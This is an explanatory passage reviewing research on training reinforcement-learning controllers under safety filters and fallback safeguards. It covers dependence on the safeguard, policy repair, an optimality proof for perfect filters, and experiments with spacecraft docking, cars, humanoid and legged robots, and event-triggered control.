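In a hypothetical example, a robot can drive at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second, and its reward is its speed. Its network learned on an open floor, where 4 was the best choice. The robot now works in a warehouse, where driving at 4 would eventually cause a crash, so the decision module rejects that command and the fallback drives at 1. The rejection does not change the network, which proposes 4 again at the next step. The robot therefore keeps driving at 1, although 3 would be safe. A network trained with this safeguard in place would have learned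 to propose 3, because proposing 3 earns a reward of 3 and proposing 4 earns only 1.

Now suppose the safeguard is a filter that changes a proposed speed of 4 to the nearest safe speed, which is 3. Proposing 3 and proposing 4 earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor 3. If the network learns to propose 4, it depends on the filter, and the robot drives well only until the filter fails or someone switches it off.

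### How often networks come to depend on a safeguard

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 networks to test this, using ten random seeds in each of 88 settings. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft, in two or three dimensions, under a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft approaches. The safeguards either switched to a fallback or filtered the command, and their boundary was either precomputed or found by simulating the fallback. The researchers used two reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO learns only from commands its current network has just issued, while SAC also reuses older experience.

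They compared five ways of training:

- without a safeguard
- without a safeguard, but with a penalty for breaking a safety rule
- with a safeguard
- with a safeguard and a penalty for each intervention
- with a safeguard, recording each corrected command as if the network had chosen it

Each finished network ran 100 times with the safeguard and 100 times without it, and a large drop in reward and success without it indicated dependence. The fall from 92% to 34% mentioned earlier came from PPO networks trained in two dimensions without a penalty. With a penalty, the fall was from 73% to 46%. In three dimensions, the penalised networks docked 89% of the time with the safeguard and 92% without it, so they showed no dependence. Within a group, some seeds produced dependent networks and others did not.

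The next table is for PPO networks docking in two dimensions, with a switching safeguard and a precomputed boundary.

| Training | Docked, safeguard on | Docked, safeguard off | Steps with an intervention, per run | Steps per run, safeguard on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60% | 47% | 269 | 451 |
| No safeguard, penalty | 67% | 68% | 1 | 763 |
| Safeguard | 85% | 83% | 242 | 349 |
| Safeguard, penalty | 88% | 89% | 1 | 710 |
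| Safeguard, corrected commands | 0% | 0% | 371 | 371 |

Only the penalty made interventions rare. Networks that trained under the safeguard without a penalty still triggered it on about 70% of steps. With the safeguard switched off, they docked almost as often but broke a safety rule on about 155 steps per run, a dependence that success rates alone would not show.

The penalised networks had almost no interventions but took about twice as long, and there were too few failed runs to explain the difference. The reward did not directly penalise time, so training gave these networks little incentive to finish quickly. If fast docking matters, the networks with 30% utilisation may have performed better.

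Recording corrected commands usually stopped PPO from improving. In the docking task, those networks triggered the safeguard at almost every step and never docked. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that interventions near the boundary kept the networks from exploring alternatives. Another likely cause is that PPO's calculations assume the recorded commands came from its own network. SAC, however, balanced the pendulum easily when trained on corrected commands.

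Across all the experiments, penalising violations without a safeguard gave the most consistent results. Where training itself has to be safe, the researchers recommend penalising interventions. They also found that training under a switching safeguard with precomputed boundaries produced the best networks, perhaps because late interventions left more room for exploration. They conclude that PPO benefits more than SAC from training under a safeguard. The docking results are weak evidence for this, because the designers had tuned the reward for PPO, and SAC docked in at most 6% of runs in the setting shown above.

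### Learning from the fallback's corrections

Engineers can use a penalty only if they can repeat the original training. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) assume they have the finished network but not its training data or reward function. Their simpler method runs the network under its safeguard, records each state with the command that reached the machine, and trains the network to reproduce those commands. It repeats these steps until the safeguard no longer intervenes.

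A network repaired this way may also copy the fallback's slowness, which is why Phan and colleagues avoided imitation in the Neural Simplex Architecture. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second stage that adjusts the recorded paths so that the commands come as close as possible to those of the original network without breaking a safety rule. The network then trains on the adjusted paths.

In one test, a simulated car had to climb out of a valley without exceeding a speed limit at the top. The original network took 83.8 steps on average but broke the limit. The simple repair took 89.3 steps, and the two-stage repair took 84.9, which eliminated about four-fifths of the added steps.

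In another test, a network drove a simulated car round a roundabout at 8 metres per second until it hit a patch of ice. Without protection, the car slid out of its lane and did not return. With the safeguard, it returned to the lane but slowed to 1.2 metres per second at one point and needed 454 control steps to finish. With the simple repair it took 440 steps, and with the two-stage repair it took 413 and never dropped below 5.2 metres per second. When the researchers removed the ice, the car with the simple repair still steered inwards at that spot and briefly crossed the lane boundary, while the car with the two-stage repair stayed in its lane. The test covered only one roundabout and one hazard, so it does not show how well the repairs work on other roads.

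Fewer interventions also saved computing time. The safety controller took 0.39 seconds on average to find a safe command, but the car needed a new one every 0.03 seconds, so the controller could not have kept up with a real car on the same computer.

Zhou and colleagues also derive a limit on the performance lost to interventions. Each step costs between 0 and 1, a run lasts H steps, and the original network is the best possible for its task. If ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions in a run, the average extra cost is at most

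ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

Their formula grows with the square of the run's length when interventions are frequent, and they conclude that the loss can too. It cannot, because H steps with a penalty of at most 1 each cannot add much more than H. Their model of the machine is deterministic, so the protected and unprotected runs are identical until the first intervention, and ε₁H is a valid limit on the loss. If H is 100 and a tenth of runs have at least three interventions while the rest have none, the formula gives about 515 and the simpler limit gives 10.

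### A proof that the right filter costs nothing

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that training under a safeguard need not limit how good a network can eventually become, although many researchers have assumed that it does. Their theorem applies to a perfect filter, which never lets the machine leave the viability kernel (the largest set of states from which some controller could keep the machine safe) and never changes a command that would keep it there.

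The theorem also assumes that every run starts inside the kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that the machine's dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. Under these conditions, the best performance a network can reach while training under the filter equals that of the best controller that is always safe. The network must still run with the same filter once it is deployed.

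The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Let φ(s, a) be the command the filter sends when the network proposes a in state s. The highest total reward available from s, with later rewards discounted by γ, satisfies

V(s) = max over all proposals a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × expected V(next state)]

Without the filter, but with a choice limited to safe commands u, the corresponding equation is

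V(s) = max over safe commands u of [r(s, u) + γ × expected V(next state)]

The filter never sends an unsafe command and passes every safe proposal through unchanged, so both equations take the maximum over the same set of commands. Since γ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best total reward is the same in both cases. A network that comes within some small amount of this best value under the filter is equally close to the best safe controller, because the commands reaching the machine are identical.

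In the warehouse example, a perfect filter would pass speeds of 1, 2 and 3 and replace 4 with one of them. The best result under the filter is 3, which is also the best safe result.

Under the theorem, a network can still depend on the filter. For example, one that always proposes 4 can also be optimal if the filter changes 4 to 3. The proof suggests penalising interventions as a remedy. Any network that relies on a perfect filter could propose the corrected commands itself and earn the same reward without interventions, so the penalty does not lower the best achievable task performance. In practice, a penalised network may still stay too far from the boundary, especially while it tries random variations during training.

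The guarantee covers final performance, not training time. It applies only if the learning algorithm finds the best solution, which is not certain with large neural networks. A dwell time breaks one of the assumptions, because the command sent then depends on the current state, the proposal and when the fallback took over. Engineers could restore the assumption by adding the remaining dwell time to the state and to the network's inputs.

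Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot that had to either reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly round a circle without crossing nearby walls. They trained SAC networks under two approximate filters. One simulated the fallback to check that the robot could stop safely, and the other used a neural network's estimate of danger. For comparison, they also trained SAC without a filter and used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected amount of rule-breaking.

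Over five seeds per method, the simulating filter allowed no violations in either task. The estimating filter allowed some, but fewer than either method without a filter. On the goal task, both filtered networks performed as well as unfiltered SAC. On the circle task, the network with the simulating filter learned faster and finished with a clearly higher reward. The researchers suggest that the filter kept it from wasting experience on crashes. They cite *Safety Filtering While Training* (2025) by Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, which reports similar gains in learning speed with predictive filters.

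These results agree with the theorem but do not show that the filtered networks reached the best safe performance, which is unknown for both tasks. The unfiltered SAC network also had an incentive to avoid violations, because a violation ended the run and any further reward. CPO used smaller networks, with 64 neurons per layer instead of the others' 256, although the paper describes the model sizes as identical. The count of zero violations excludes any that occurred during the two million simulated steps used to train the fallback, which is more than ten times the training budget for either task.

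### What a conservative filter still costs

Real filters are rarely perfect, for the reasons given earlier: weak fallbacks, approximate proofs, allowances for error, and rules based only on the fallback. Oh et al. acknowledge that an overly restrictive filter may reduce performance.

Part of the proof still holds if a filter keeps the machine inside a smaller region and passes every command that would keep it there. Training can then reach the best performance the filter permits, but the proof doesn't establish how close this is to the best safe performance.

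If the warehouse safeguard passes only speeds of 1 and 2 metres per second, the best permitted speed is 2 and the best safe speed is 3. A network that keeps proposing 4 and getting 1 is 2 metres per second slower than the best safe controller. Training under the safeguard can recover 1 metre per second by teaching the network to propose 2. The remaining loss comes from the safeguard's conservatism, and only a safeguard that also permits 3 can recover it. A report that the network reaches 100% of the permitted performance would leave out this remaining loss.

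Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measure both losses in *FAITH*. FAITH trains a safety filter from simulated experience and trains the main network through that filter, using only the task reward. In the simplest test, an object moves along a line with limited acceleration. It must stay within one unit of the centre, but its reward rises as it approaches targets two units away, so the best safe controller stays close to the limit.

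| Controller | Total reward | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, calculated exactly | −219.4 | 100% |
| PPO trained through an exact filter | −219.4 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.6 | 100% |
| FAITH, main network trained without the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% |
| PPO trained through a cruder filter | −241.4 | 99.95% |

The cruder filter ignores the limit on acceleration. PPO networks trained through it scored about 22 points below the best safe controller. Their scores varied by only about 0.01 between seeds, and PPO reached the best score through the exact filter, so the cruder filter was almost certainly responsible for the loss. Training the FAITH network without its filter lowered its score by only about 10 points. In this task, choosing a better filter mattered more than training under it. Loosening the cruder filter raised the score to −187.5, but then every run broke the limit.

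### Adding a filter to a finished network

Training under the filter mattered much more in another FAITH experiment, where a simulated car had to circle quickly without leaving its permitted area. The average reward was 19.2 when the network trained through the filter and 9.0 when it did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the network not having adapted to the filter. A worse filter may also explain part of the drop, because FAITH trains the filter and the network together, and the unadapted network filled the training data with unsafe proposals. The experiment used only three seeds, and the lower result varied widely between them.

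When the researchers froze a finished filter and trained a new PPO network under it, the network reached a reward of 18.5 with no violations. Engineers could therefore keep a verified safeguard fixed and train new networks to suit it. If they later move the switching boundary, the network may need further training.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints walking near areas reserved for people. FAITH kept 99.95% of runs safe and retained 97% of the unprotected network's reward. A simpler filter, added to the finished walking network, retained 86% or 90% at the same safety level, depending on its setting. A looser setting of the simpler filter also retained 97% and kept 99.71% of runs safe. Over 4,096 runs, that is about 12 unsafe runs, compared with about 2 for FAITH. The two filters differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

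When the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each run, FAITH lost more performance than the simpler filter. It kept 85.5% of runs safe with an average reward of 80, while the simpler filter kept 84.5% safe with an average reward of 115.5. FAITH had learned to let the robot fall away from the protected area when the robot could not both stay clear and keep its balance. Some pushes may have made a violation unavoidable, and the optimality theorem does not cover those cases.

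A competitive game gives a cleaner comparison because every network used the same filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated a game between four-legged robots in which attackers try to reach a touchdown line and defenders try to stop them. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. They first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to force such failures, then trained networks to play under that filter. They also trained networks with four other safety methods and tested each with and without the filter. The table gives the results for the game with one attacker and one defender.

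| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter added later | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the run after a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| CPO | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |

The networks trained under the filter won 77.5% of their games and played safely in 87.9%. Every other method won less than half its games once the filter was added. Wu and colleagues explain that networks unfamiliar with the filter kept proposing unsafe actions in some situations, so the filter intervened often. Networks trained under it learned tactics that avoided needless interventions, even though training did not penalize them.

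Adding the filter after training helped CPO, probably because its robots had been losing many games through violations. For the network trained by ending runs early, the filter cut wins by 22 percentage points without improving safety. In a symmetrical version of the game, where both robots tried to score, adding the filter changed win rates much less, with effects ranging from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 7.4. The networks trained under the filter still won 76.5% of games, well ahead of the rest.

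Wu and colleagues extend the optimality theorem to such games. With perfect filters, if neither player can do better by changing strategy in the filtered game, neither can do better by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. The proof does not cover opponents that may break the rules, but the simulated tournament included unfiltered opponents. In the symmetrical game, the strongest opponent beat the new networks by 11 percentage points on average and beat the others by 54 to 75 points.

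The researchers also tested a real robot against a person, ten times in each role. The robot scored in 7 of 10 attacks with the network trained under the filter, and in 5 of 10 with the best rival controller. The rival controllers had no filter in these trials, so the difference could come from the filter, the training or chance.

### Does the override help, or the penalty?

Many experiments introduce a safeguard that overrides unsafe commands together with a reward penalty for triggering it. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (*Learning When to Act*, 2026) studied networks that choose both a command and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals save communication and computing, so the average interval is the main measure of performance. The safeguard predicts one step ahead. If the result looks unsafe, a conventional controller takes over with the shortest interval,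 and the network loses 100 points.

Removing both the override and the penalty shortened the intervals. The researchers also tested a version with no override and a penalty whose size adjusted during training.

| Task | Override and penalty | Neither | Adaptive penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.304 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.149 s |
| Drone moving in a plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 0.188 s |

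With the adaptive penalty alone, intervals were shorter than with no safeguard on two of the three tasks, and the drone exceeded its tilt threshold on 35% of steps. The override therefore seems to have provided most of the benefit, although the two penalties were not identical. In spacecraft docking, however, Hamilton and colleagues found that a penalty alone did about as well as a penalty with a safeguard. The results may differ because long intervals push a machine towards its limits, while a spacecraft can dock slowly and stay well away from them.

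The benefit largely disappeared for a drone moving in three dimensions. Haroon and colleagues measured an average interval of 0.302 seconds with the safeguard and about 0.310 without it, although the drone tilted roughly twice as much without it. An adaptive penalty alone also reached about 0.31 seconds with no violations. This network was trained with SAC, and the safeguard never intervened after training.

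The two studies also had different results for PPO, which benefited most from the safeguard in the 2022 experiments but did badly here. On the pendulum, its best average interval was about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 seconds for a method that stores and reuses past experience. Haroon and colleagues suggest that such methods learn more from rare, large penalties. The best algorithm may therefore depend on how the designers set the reward.

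Training under a safeguard also cannot help if the task leaves the network no permitted way to do well. When the pendulum's interval was fixed at 0.4 seconds and the network chose only the command, the safeguard intervened on 80.6% of steps, and the average interval fell to 0.118 seconds. A network that could also choose the interval averaged 0.396 seconds with almost no interventions, because it could update sooner whenever the pendulum became hard to control.
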